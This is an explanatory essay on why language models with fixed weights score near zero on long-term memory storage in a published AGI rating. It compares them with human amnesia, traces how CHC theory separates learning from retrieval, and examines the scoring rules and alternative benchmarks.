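# Long-Term Memory and Continual Learning in Language Models: Why They Score Near Zero and Whether It Limits General Capability

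## Remembering and learning in people and in language models

Continual learning means gaining new knowledge and skills over a sequence of experiences without losing the old ones. People do this all the time. A clerk is better at her job in her sixth month than in her first week, mostly because of what she learned in between. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire nearly all their abilities in training, before the public uses them, and ordinary conversations afterwards don't change anything inside them. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) rated two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, on ten broad human abilities, and both scored 0% for storing new long-term memories. They think this is perhaps the biggest obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI at least as versatile and proficient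 in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as memory, since the word means different things for a brain and a program.

### Weights, context window and session

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large set of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. The weights start out random. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The training program compares the prediction with the real continuation, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the prediction, and adjusts all the weights at once. After enough rounds on text from close to the whole public internet, the weights hold French vocabulary, the rules of chess and a great deal of chemistry. Each fact depends on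 very many weights, which it shares with very many other facts, so adding something new can damage what was there before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Developers then adjust the weights further, for example using human ratings of sample answers, and release the model. After that, the weights stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, gives the example of a user who tells a model in a chat that it did a good job, which has no effect on the weights. Keeping the weights fixed has advantages. If all feedback changed the model, malicious users could make it racist, and well-meaning users would probably erode its original training over time. Safety tests done before release might also no longer hold, as the computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out. Developers therefore release updates in batches, as new versions. Transformer describes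 an update as retraining on all the old material plus the new, which overstates the work involved, since developers can also continue training an existing model with some older data mixed in.

A model in use works from two things, its weights and its context window. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to a working memory. The window holds the user's question, any documents, the application's standing instructions and the earlier messages of the conversation. Kumari (2026) explains in *AI amnesia* that, in a basic setup, the model cannot recall those earlier messages on its own, so the application has to provide them again.

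A session is one continuous interaction between a user and a model. When the user starts a new session, the context window is empty except for whatever the application's designers put in it. Within a session, a model's behaviour can change a good deal. For example, if a model sees a few examples of an unfamiliar notation, it will usually continue in that notation. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the window.

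### How people remember

The review *Engram neurons* defines memory as a change in behaviour that comes from experience and outlasts the stimuli that produced it. In-context learning does not meet this definition, because the change in behaviour disappears once the text is no longer in the model's context.

Neuroscientists usually divide remembering into stages. *Neurosteroids Involvement in the Epigenetic Control of Memory Formation and Storage* lists four: encoding, consolidation, storage and retrieval. When you meet a new neighbour, for example, encoding turns the sound of his name and the sight of his face into a first trace in the brain. The trace is fragile, and consolidation gradually makes it more permanent. Storage keeps it over the months in which nobody mentions him, and retrieval is recalling his name when he waves from across the street. A failure at any stage looks much the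 same from outside, because in each case you can't recall the name.

In the standard account of consolidation, as *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory* describes it, new information is first stored in both the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Over weeks, months or longer, the hippocampus guides a reorganisation, after which the memory in the cortex no longer depends on it. Researchers still dispute whether detailed memories of personal events ever become fully independent of the hippocampus.

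The discussion so far concerns long-term memory. Working memory, by contrast, is the small amount of information that a person holds in active attention and manipulates, such as a phone number between reading and dialling it. *The Magical Mystery Four* (Cowan, 2010) puts the central limit of working memory in young adults at three to five meaningful items.

Good evidence that working memory and long-term memory are separate comes from a patient known in the literature as H.M. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain to relieve his epilepsy. H.M. kept his intelligence and most of what he had known before, apart from roughly the last three years. But he could no longer form new memories of facts and events, a condition called anterograde amnesia. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M* (Squire and Wixted, 2011) describes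 an experiment in which participants heard a string of digits repeatedly until they could recall it correctly, and then heard a string one digit longer. Healthy volunteers made their first errors at eight digits and eventually managed strings of up to twenty. H.M. recalled six digits at the first attempt but never managed seven, even after hearing the same string 25 times. Six digits fitted into his working memory, but the seventh required long-term memory, in which he could no longer store new facts.

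Elapsed time affected H.M.'s forgetting less than one might expect. He could remember a three-digit number for fifteen minutes by rehearsing it continuously, but he forgot the whole episode once something distracted him.

Researchers long argued over whether patients like him fail to store new memories or store them but cannot retrieve them. Squire and Wixted favor the first explanation, and their best evidence comes from temporary amnesia, such as the kind that follows electroconvulsive therapy. When these patients recover, they can learn again, but they still cannot remember events from the amnesic period. If they had stored memories of those events, they should have been able to recall at least some of them after recovering.

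### Where the amnesia comparison holds and where it breaks

Several writers have compared language models to people with this condition, and it is easy to see why. Hendrycks and colleagues write of an "amnesia" that forces a system to relearn its context in every interaction. The publication Transformer likens an assistant with saved notes to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his own body. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, develops the comparison most fully. It describes a model as having vast knowledge in its weights and a large context window, but no way to move information from the window into the weights, so every session begins from the same fixed point. H.M.'s memory also had something like the date at which a model's training data ends. He recognised people who had become famous between the 1920s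 and the 1940s at least as well as other people his age did, but did badly with those of the 1950s and 1960s.

The comparison fails first on size. Cowan's limit is three to five items, while a window of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) holds about as much as a 300-page book, by the essay's estimate. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window* gives one million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and equates 200,000 with some 500 pages, so a million would be about 2,500 pages. A change of subject also doesn't erase the window, whereas distraction made H.M. lose the number he was rehearsing. An amnesic lawyer could not absorb a case file and argue from it an hour later, but a model can work from the whole file as long as the session lasts. The essay overstates this by calling it perfect recall, since Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline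 as the token count grows, an effect it calls context rot. Still, much work that would require long-term memory in a person fits inside a single session for a model.

The patient is better off in another respect, because amnesia spares some kinds of learning. The psychologist Brenda Milner had H.M. trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. In a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2013), she recalled that he learned the skill at a normal rate, although on the last trial he was unaware of ever having done the task. Later work found many more kinds of learning that survive in amnesia. Squire and Wixted group them as nondeclarative memory, which is expressed in performance, unlike declarative memory, the conscious recollection of facts and events. Profoundly amnesic patients even learned which object to choose in each of eight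 pairs, but they needed more than 1,000 trials, against fewer than 80 for healthy volunteers, and their performance collapsed when the experimenters changed the format of the task.

A model with frozen weights doesn't retain skill this way, and after a thousand rounds of practice in one session it starts the next exactly as skilled as before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* cautions that the star-tracing experiment doesn't cleanly separate skill from knowledge, because H.M. received verbal instructions afresh each time and could use them while he drew. That seems right, but a model can also be given fresh instructions each day, and it still doesn't improve from one day to the next.

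The causes of amnesia also differ. H.M. lost the brain tissue that forms new memories. Developers can put new information into a model's weights by training it, but they don't do this while the model is in use. The model's amnesia is therefore partly their choice, though one that would be hard to reverse safely.

### What "memory" can mean for a model

People use "memory" to mean three different things, which causes much confusion. A model asked for the boiling point of water draws on knowledge that training fixed in its weights. When a user pastes in a contract and asks about clause 12, the model draws on material in the current session. To answer a question about what the user said last Tuesday, it needs new information that was saved for later. The 0% rating concerns this third kind of memory. Public talk of "AI amnesia" often mixes the three up. Kumari finds the term applied to details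 that a model overlooks in a long chat, preferences that an application fails to bring into a new chat, and abilities that decline after further training. These problems have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Suppose a user works for a firm whose financial year begins on 1 April. On Monday she asks an assistant for a summary of first-quarter sales and gets the figures for January to March. She tells it that her firm's first quarter runs from April to June. The assistant redoes the summary and gets the quarters right for the rest of the session, because the correction is still in its context window. On Friday she opens a new session and asks for a chart of third-quarter costs.

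If the model has no memory feature, its chart wrongly covers July to September. The correction is in neither of the places the model works from, and even fifty corrections on Monday would have made no difference. She might have done better by reopening Monday's conversation, because the correction would probably still be there. However, Anthropic notes that chat interfaces may drop the oldest material from the context window to make room for new material.

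Now suppose the application saves notes. On Monday it records in an external store that this user's financial year starts on 1 April. On Friday it places that note in the window ahead of her request, and the chart covers October to December. To her this looks like remembering, and for her purposes it may be as good. But the application had to word the note so that it still made sense four days later, and retrieve it for a request that mentions neither April nor sales. The model then had to apply the note only where it belonged, which is harder than it sounds if her next question concerns a supplier that reports by calendar year. The blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 using saved notes in answers where they were irrelevant, while Claude ignored the same irrelevant note. That is one person's experience, though the author also finds that newer models use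 such notes more successfully.

In the last version, a person or an automatic process turns Monday's correction into training examples and updates the weights overnight. On Friday the window contains no note, so anything the assistant gets right comes from the altered weights. How much it gets right depends on the training examples. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, on invented facts. Models trained on the bare statement of a fact could recite it but did much worse on questions that required using it. Training on varied restatements of the same fact cut the gap between reciting and using from 27.4 points to 5.4. So if the overnight update used only a bare statement of the correction, the assistant might correctly state that the year begins in April but still draw the chart for July to September.

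The update would also have to be stored separately, because all of a model's users normally share one set of weights and most of them don't work for this firm. It could go in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original ones stay fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a long-term memory for AI might take roughly this form.

Even if the update works perfectly and the chart is right, the assistant has only retained a fact and may be no better at the job. A human assistant who got the same correction on Monday might have looked up how the firm numbers its budget periods by Friday, and at her next employer she would ask about the financial year before drawing a chart. Continual learning includes this kind of improvement as well as remembering facts, so it is much harder for a system to achieve. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook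 on the subject, told the publication Transformer that a system capable of human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, figure out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the result without overwriting old memories. Neither keeping notes nor getting the Friday chart right requires these abilities.

This raises three questions. Why are models rated near zero for long-term memory when they can work from hundreds of pages at once and the products built on them often keep notes? Should a system's memory include only its weights, or also its context window and notes? And is the lack of long-term memory the main limit on general capability, or can longer windows and better notes largely compensate for it?

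## How the theory of human abilities separates learning from retrieval

GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored 0% on an ability that psychologists first defined for people. Hendrycks and colleagues took most of their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification that psychologists derived from people's scores on mental tests and that now guides the design of most major intelligence tests. Current versions of the theory treat learning something new and retrieving something already known as separate abilities. For years before 2018, the theory treated them as one, and researchers still disagree about how well tests can distinguish them.

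### Broad and narrow abilities

CHC theory arranges abilities in three levels. The top level is general intelligence, or *g*, which the theory includes because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Below it are broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), processing speed and working memory. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, which correspond to particular kinds of task. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 broad abilities and more than 70 narrow ones.

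McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts how the test author Richard Woodcock got John Horn and John Carroll to accept the common label CHC in 1999, mainly to make communication easier among teams developing two test batteries. The two still disagreed about *g*, which Carroll thought might reflect something real in the brain and Horn regarded as a by-product of the statistics. McGrew now recommends the plural, "CHC theories."

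### How factor analysis works

Researchers cannot observe a broad ability directly, so they give many tests to many people and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They then use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would produce those correlations.

Suppose a few hundred people take four tests. In two of them they learn something new: they retell a story they have just heard, and they learn which names belong to which faces. In the other two they have a minute to name animals and a minute to produce words beginning with S. These correlations are invented:

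| | Story | Names and faces | Animals | S-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 1.00 | | | |
| Names and faces | 0.60 | 1.00 | | |
| Animals | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | |
| S-words | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

A single memory ability cannot explain the correlations in the table. If it did, each test would have a loading, a number for how strongly its scores depend on that ability, and the correlation between any two tests would equal the product of their loadings. Multiplying the story–names correlation by the animals–S-words correlation would then give the same result as multiplying story–animals by names–S-words, since both are products of the same four loadings. Instead, the first result is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 and the second is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Chance could produce a small difference in real data, but a gap this wide in a few hundred people rules out a single factor.

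Two factors fit these correlations exactly. The learning tests load on one factor and the fluency tests on the other, with every loading at about 0.77, the square root of 0.60. Two tests of the same kind then correlate at 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.60. For tests of different kinds, we multiply 0.60 by the correlation between the factors, so that correlation must be 0.5 to give 0.30. In this group, then, good learners tend to be fluent too, but there are many exceptions.

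The calculation only groups the tests. The researcher supplies the names "learning" and "fluency" after looking at what the tests in each group have in common. According to McGrew, Carroll thought that tests on different factors probably draw on different mental processes, but he was much more cautious about inferring that tests on the same factor draw on the same process.

### From one memory ability to two

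Carroll separated learning from retrieval in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), which reanalysed more than 460 earlier data sets. One of his eight broad abilities was general memory and learning. Another was broad retrieval ability, measured by tests in which people quickly produce many words or ideas. Raymond Cattell had also listed memory and retrieval fluency separately.

The combined theory merged learning and retrieval into one broad ability. McGrew's 2009 article in the journal *Intelligence*, which did much to spread CHC theory, calls this ability long-term storage and retrieval (Glr). It covers storing new information and later retrieving it fluently. The grouping is logical because people can only retrieve what they have stored, but it meant that learning a list of names and quickly naming animals counted towards the same ability.

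In 2018 Joel Schneider and McGrew divided Glr into learning efficiency (Gl), the ability to learn, store and consolidate new information over time, and retrieval fluency (Gr), the speed and ease with which people recall stored knowledge. They did so mainly because tests of the two abilities repeatedly fell into separate groups in factor analyses. The newest edition of the Woodcock–Johnson, a widely used test battery, adopts the division. *WJ V Technical Abstract* (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, 2025) cites 15 to 20 years of factor-analytic research to justify this. A psychologist can now report how well someone stores new information separately from how quickly they recall old information.

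The main narrow abilities, with the codes psychologists use for them, look like this in practice:

| Narrow ability | Broad ability | Sample task |
|---|---|---|
| Associative memory (MA) | Gl | Learn which name goes with which face, then give the name when shown the face |
| Meaningful memory (MM) | Gl | Listen to a short story and retell it in as much detail as possible |
| Free-recall memory (M6) | Gl | Hear a long list of unrelated words, then repeat as many as possible in any order |
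| Ideational fluency (FI) | Gr | Name as many animals as possible in a minute |
| Word fluency (FW) | Gr | Produce words that begin with S |
| Naming facility (NA) | Gr | Name pictures of everyday objects as fast as possible |
| Expressional fluency (FE) | Gr | Say "it is raining hard" in as many ways as possible |
| Alternative solution fluency (SP) | Gr | List ways to hold a door open without a doorstop |
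| Figural fluency (FF) | Gr | Turn a circle into as many different drawings as possible |

Gl tasks require the person to learn material that the examiner supplies during the test, whereas Gr tasks require them to retrieve material they already know and may have learned decades ago.

However, fluency scores depend on more than access to memory. *The abilities associated with verbal fluency performance* (2013) reports tests on 93 healthy people aged 18 to 35. Scores for producing words that start with a given letter were associated with verbal ability and processing speed, while scores for producing words from a given category were associated with working memory and a separate measure of word retrieval.

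### Do the two factors separate reliably?

There is fairly good evidence that fluency tests don't belong with learning tests. Jewsbury and Bowden (2017), in *Construct Validity of Fluency and Implications for the Factorial Structure of Memory*, examined five data sets and found that fluency was more closely related to processing speed and acquired knowledge than to Glr. Fluency could also form a broad factor of its own, so the results support removing it from Glr but don't settle exactly where it belongs.

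Carroll ran into the same problem. Shortly before he died in 2003, he and McGrew analysed 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19, and McGrew completed the work in 2022. In the final model, a test of learning names loaded on a learning factor at 0.48, and a test of learning words for unfamiliar symbols at 0.44. The Retrieval Fluency test loaded on a speed factor instead, at only 0.25. The model separated learning from fluency but had no retrieval factor.

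*Evidence of Validity for a Newly Developed Digital Cognitive Test Battery* reports figures close to those in the invented example. Its learning and fluency factors correlate at 0.53, but fluency correlates at 0.78 with processing speed, so it looks more like speed than learning. The learning factor is based on two scores from one word-list test, each with a loading of 0.87, while the two fluency tests load at only 0.51. By the multiplication rule above, the fluency tests should correlate about as strongly with the learning scores (0.24) as with each other (0.26). The model still needs two factors, because the two products that would match under a single factor are 0.20 and 0.06. But they differ mainly because the two learning scores correlate so strongly, as expected of scores from the same word list.

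Some tests of Gl may also be poor measures of it. In *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023) analyzed scores from 3,258 people aged 9 to 19, using a method that doesn't assume hidden factors. They linked two tests only if the scores still correlated after removing what each shared with all the other tests. Two fluency tests were strongly linked, which supports Gr as a separate ability. But the researchers left both of the battery's Gl tests out of the main analysis, partly because earlier reviews doubted that they were good measures, and putting them back made the overall pattern less clear. A supplementary analysis did suggest that long-term memory has separate learning and retrieval aspects. Even so, the researchers concluded that Gl needs further study with tests from other batteries.

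One of those two tests, the one with words for unfamiliar symbols, no longer counts towards Gl in the new Woodcock–Johnson. LaForte and colleagues classify it under visual processing and fluid reasoning. The battery's Gl score now comes from two story-based tests. In one, according to its publisher Riverside Insights, people hear short recorded stories and retell them. A good vocabulary probably helps with that, so the score may partly reflect what people knew before the test.

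Other researchers doubt that broad abilities are worth scoring at all. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2019 papers on the limits of CHC theory, one by John Wasserman and one by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom. Canivez and his collaborators argue that once *g* is accounted for, scores for broad abilities add too little information, and are too unreliable, for psychologists to interpret. In the invented table, *g* could account for the 0.30 that all four tests share, leaving learning to explain only the extra 0.30 between the two learning tests. In one version of the model in McGrew's analysis of the 46 tests, the learning factor loads on *g* at 0.83. Squaring that loading gives the share of the differences in learning that *g* would explain, which is 69%, leaving 31% for anything specific to learning.

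McGrew and colleagues reply that Canivez's group uses a method that assumes a dominant *g* from the start, and that some broad abilities predict school achievement even after *g* is taken into account. The second point offers little support for Gl and Gr, at least in mathematics, where recent evidence, according to Niileksela and colleagues, has not shown a strong relation between either ability and achievement.

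Critics also say the evidence is circular, because the developers of the Woodcock–Johnson tests designed them around the theory and then used data from those tests to confirm it. McGrew, who has worked on both the theory and the tests, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. He accepts that the criticism had some force in the early years but considers it moot today. He points to a study of 66 tests from six intelligence batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the CHC classification of all but one test.

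The best-supported finding is that fluency tests don't measure learning. For rating AI systems, this matters more than whether fluency is really distinct from speed. Evidence from outside factor analysis also supports the distinction between learning and retrieval. The amnesic patient H.M. kept most of his old knowledge but could hardly add to it. Correlations among healthy people can hide such a split, because two abilities may vary together until injury or disease damages one of them. For example, immediate and delayed recall scores are closely correlated in healthy people but can diverge in patients with Alzheimer's disease.

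### Why the division matters for machines

In a fluency test, a person can name only animals she has learned about at some point. A good score is therefore some evidence that she can learn, though weaker evidence of how well she learns now. This inference fails for a language model, because it can list animals from its training data without being able to retain a new one.

Hendrycks and colleagues score storage and retrieval separately. They give GPT-5 none of the ten available points for storage and four of ten for retrieval, where they also count whether the model makes things up. A combined score of 4 out of 20 would look like a generally poor memory and hide that storage is missing altogether. Similarly, a model with full marks for retrieval and none for storage would have a combined score of 50%, the same as a person who is middling at both. After a month in a new job, that person would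 know her colleagues' names and the firm's procedures, while the model would know none of them unless somebody supplied them again.

Gl was called learning efficiency in 2018, but LaForte and colleagues call it long-term storage, as do Niileksela and colleagues, who include Schneider. Efficiency is how much effort someone needs to learn something, such as how many times they have to hear a list before they can repeat it, while storage is how much of the list they still know a week later. People who learn faster also tend to remember more after a delay, as *Individual Differences in Learning Efficiency* describes. This is a little surprising, because in experiments, conditions that slow learning tend to improve later memory.

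There is no reason to expect the same relation in a language model. In-context learning is efficient but stores nothing. Training can store facts in the weights, though often inefficiently. A test of whether a model can learn therefore has to measure how many examples the model needs and, separately, how much it retains once those examples have left the context window.

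## How current models came to be scored at zero

Hendrycks and colleagues measure long-term memory storage only by how much a model retains, not by how quickly it learns. The examiner shows the model something new, lets time pass, and then asks the model to recall it. This test is worth 10 of the 100 points in their AGI score, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it.

### The nine storage tests

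The ten points cover three kinds of memory. Associative memory links previously unrelated things, meaningful memory keeps the gist of a story or an event, and verbatim memory reproduces something exactly.

| Kind | Subtest | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Cross-modal association | 2 | Learn which name goes with which face, voice or fictional character |
| Associative | Personalization adherence | 1 | Go on using the Oxford comma because the user once asked for it |
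| Associative | Procedural association | 1 | Learn an invented cipher, then encrypt a message when given only its name |
| Meaningful | Story recall | 1 | Read a new 3,000-word story, then answer questions about its plot and characters |
| Meaningful | Movie recall | 1 | Watch a film, then explain what its characters wanted |
| Meaningful | Episodic context recall | 1 | Say whether the user mentioned one topic before or after another |
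| Verbatim | Short sequence recall | 1 | Reproduce a phone number, a limerick or a three-step proof |
| Verbatim | Set recall | 1 | Name the items on a list of 10–20 words |
| Verbatim | Design recall | 1 | Redraw a circuit diagram with its labels |

In most of the examples the delay is "48 hours' worth of experiences," but it is a week for the user's preferences and one of the procedures.

Only one of the nine subtests, set recall, has a numerical pass mark, and the examiner has to judge what is good enough on the rest. To pass set recall, the model must name at least 90% of the words on the list, and at least 90% of the words it names must come from the list. Most adults would probably fail this two days after hearing 20 words once. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a perfect AGI score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, but they give no human results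 for any of the subtests.

### Two rules that settle the result

In all nine subtests, the examiner must ask for the material in a new session, not the one in which the model first saw it, and must disable external tools such as internet search. Hendrycks and colleagues adopt these rules to test long-term storage rather than working memory.

Here is what happens to a model with fixed weights on the story test:

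1. On Monday the examiner pastes the story into a session. It fits easily in the context window, and the model can answer detailed questions about it.
2. Reading the story changes nothing in the weights.
3. On Wednesday the examiner opens a new session. The window now contains the questions but not the story.
4. With tools disabled, no program can fetch the story from an external store and put it back into the window.
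5. The model has only its weights to work from, and they are the same as before it read the story. Its answers are therefore no better than those of an identical model that never saw the story at all.

Since the story is new, the model can only guess or admit that it doesn't know. Neither better reasoning nor a longer context window helps. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 both available points for working memory in text, which they also test without tools, but within a single session. So the same model can get full marks for recalling a list of words within a session and none for recalling it in a later one.

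The comparison with an identical model that never saw the material would be a useful control, because a model can sometimes pass without remembering anything. For example, a model that already uses the Oxford comma by habit will seem to have remembered the user's instruction to use it. Only the story apparently has to be new, so a model may know the plot of a famous film from its training data. An examiner would have to use an unreleased film or subtract the score the model would get without watching.

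*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), by Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott, explains the zero in the same way. It points out that storage is the only one of the ten domains in which both models scored zero. Khoja also worked on the rating.

### Why zero means something else for retrieval

Retrieval is also worth ten points, and both models got four, all for fluency. Fluency is worth six points, one for each of six types of task, from naming uses for a pencil to drawing designs. To earn a point, a model has to do at least as well as a typical well-educated adult, usually within 60 seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say which two fluency points the models missed, but the most likely are drawing and naming objects in a slideshow, which requires live video or screen input. They report that GPT-4 could not see or produce images.

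The other four points are for not making things up, and neither model got any. One sample question is what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and a good answer is that there was no such campaign. The formal requirement is a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions from OpenAI, again without tools. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of the questions. Anthropic's Claude models did so much less often, though still more often than people.

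A model with fixed weights could have scored above zero on hallucination. Developers can lower its hallucination rate before release, for instance by training it to admit ignorance, and some have reduced the rate more than others. No such training would earn the model a point for storage, because it lacks the part needed to store new memories.

### Does the storage score measure an ability?

Anyone who knows that a model's weights are fixed can predict its storage score without running a test, so the score may seem to add no information beyond that fact about the architecture.

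I think that goes too far — scratch the architecture, and the failure is still there for the user.

The amnesic patient H.M. really couldn't remember, even though doctors who knew which part of his brain was gone could have predicted that he would fail a test of delayed recall. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave GPT-4 zero for visual processing because it couldn't take in images, while GPT-5, which can, got four points. Their rules on memory storage cover sessions and tools but don't mention weights, so a system with built-in memory outside its weights could pass.

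A model that is one engineering step away from lasting memory gets the same storage score, zero, as one that is nowhere near it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storage, although the total score rose from 27% to 57% between them.

### Is a memory feature a tool?

In the storage rules, Hendrycks and colleagues give only one example of an external tool, internet search. Many assistants, however, save notes about a user and load them into later sessions without being asked. These notes resemble a tool because they sit outside the model, but they come with the product and the user never has to call on them. The researchers ran GPT-5 in ChatGPT's "Auto" mode, which suggests that they tested the product, but they don't report whether its memory feature was on. They would probably disable the notes, since elsewhere they describe retrieval from a database as a workaround for missing memory.

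The choice matters a good deal. The tally below compares the strict reading, which disables saved notes, with a lenient one, which allows them. The lenient column is an illustration, not a test result, and assumes an application that saves text accurately, word for word where necessary, and always finds the right note, but can't save pictures or sound.

| Subtest | Strict | Lenient (illustrative) | Reason for the lenient score |
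|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-modal association | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Notes can hold a character's hobby but not a voice or a face |
| Personalization adherence | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | A preference fits in one line |
| Procedural association | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | The steps can be written down |
| Story recall | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | A summary is enough for the gist |
| Movie recall | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | The model would first have to follow a whole film |
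| Episodic context recall | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Dated notes give the order of events |
| Short sequence recall | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | The note contains the exact text |
| Set recall | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | The note contains the list |
| Design recall | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | Text is a poor record of a layout |
| **Total** | **0 of 10** | **6 of 10** | |

On the lenient reading, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 63% with no change to the model. Real products would probably score lower, because they save only some of what users tell them and sometimes apply a saved note where it isn't relevant. But the score of zero clearly depends on what the examiner counts as part of the system.

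### What 48 hours means to a model

The test is hard for people because they have many other experiences in the two days between learning and recall. A model with fixed weights has no experiences between sessions, so it would do just as badly after five seconds as after 48 hours.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't define "48 hours' worth of experiences," but one could estimate the amount from reading. An adult reading at 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through 480,000 words in two days, or roughly 640,000 tokens. That would fit inside the million-token window of some Claude models, but a week of such reading, at about 2.2 million tokens, would not. If the session never changed, a model might therefore pass some of the 48-hour tests by keeping everything in its context window, although accuracy tends to fall as the window fills. Starting a new session guarantees a score of zero,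 regardless of the delay.

The delay would start to matter for a system that kept updating its weights, because each update could damage what it had stored earlier. Examiners would then have to specify how much the system learns during the delay, since remembering something after two idle days would be far easier than after two days of constant training.

### The missing trial data

Khoja and Hiscott write that the team tested both models in all ten domains. The published results for storage consist only of a zero for each of the three kinds of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues give no transcripts, number of trials or scores for the nine subtests. They describe their definition as "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset" and invite readers to grade systems themselves. They report the score as 0% in the table and "near 0%" in the discussion.

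The lack of trial data hardly matters for storage, because the strict rules guarantee a zero, but it matters more for the other scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, quotes a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the current figure, and outsiders can't check either number without trial data. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A newer model with fixed weights would also get zero for storage under the strict reading, but its other nine scores would need new tests.

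### What the zero does to the total

The total is a plain average, so a zero in one domain takes only ten points off it. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a critique of this kind of scoring, proposes different weights, based partly on how closely each ability is tied to general intelligence in people. Reasoning counts for 14%, and storage and retrieval count for 7% each. Applied to the published scores, these weights would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%, partly because its worst domain would count for less.

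Fourati argues instead that strengths shouldn't make up for a total failure. One of his alternatives is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth and arrives at 16% for GPT-5. That figure depends heavily on the constant, since making it a thousand times smaller or larger would halve or double the result.

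The overall score is still sensitive to storage. Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storage and is otherwise unchanged. On the published scores, its plain average would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would be about 54%. The apparent importance of the missing memory therefore depends largely on which average is used, and neither average is evidence of what such a system could do at work.

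### Google DeepMind's alternative

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), divides abilities differently, listing ten faculties that include learning and memory. It defines learning as the ability to acquire new knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction, and memory as the ability to store and retrieve information over time. Learning includes forming concepts, picking up a language, and improving through practice or reward. Memory includes world knowledge, memory for events and skills, and remembering to do something later, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. It also includes forgetting information that is wrong or out of date.

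Burnell and colleagues call it a failure of learning when a system can recall old facts but can't update them, and a failure of memory when it learns something and later loses it. A model that answers questions about a story on Monday but can't answer them on Wednesday would thus have a failure of memory. They concede that the two faculties may be hard to separate in practice, and they add in a note that a robust system should retain what it learns.

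They also decline to divide memory into short-term and long-term because, they argue, these are mechanisms of the human brain that may not apply to AI. They define memory by how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. Under that definition, a model with fixed weights wouldn't necessarily score zero, because it remembers a great deal within a session and its world knowledge also counts as memory. Its overall memory score might even be high, which would hide the gap that Hendrycks and colleagues expose by scoring storage separately.

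Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate a model from its other components. Saved notes would presumably count as part of the system. The researchers acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. At a minimum, they require that human participants get the same tools. That would make the word-list test nearly worthless, since a person with a notepad can reproduce 20 words after any delay.

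In their testing procedure, examiners first give the system a wide range of independently checked tasks, which they keep private so that developers can't train on them. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms on each faculty. This would supply the human comparison that the nine storage tests lack. But Burnell and colleagues propose no specific memory tasks, and the three profiles they present are hypothetical, not ratings of real systems.

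In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a Google competition to build the missing tests, hosted on Kaggle, a data science contest platform. It offered $200,000 in prizes, with entries due by 16 April and results by 1 June. The competition covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in existing tests. These included learning but not memory, so entrants would have had to submit any test of what a system retains between sessions under learning.

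## Giving human memory tests to language models

For well over a century, psychologists have tested people's ability to learn and retain new material, and Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their storage tests from that work. Other researchers have given language models the human tests, or similar ones, and the models usually do very well. In nearly all of these studies, the material was still in the model's context window when it answered the questions, so those results are consistent with a storage score of zero.

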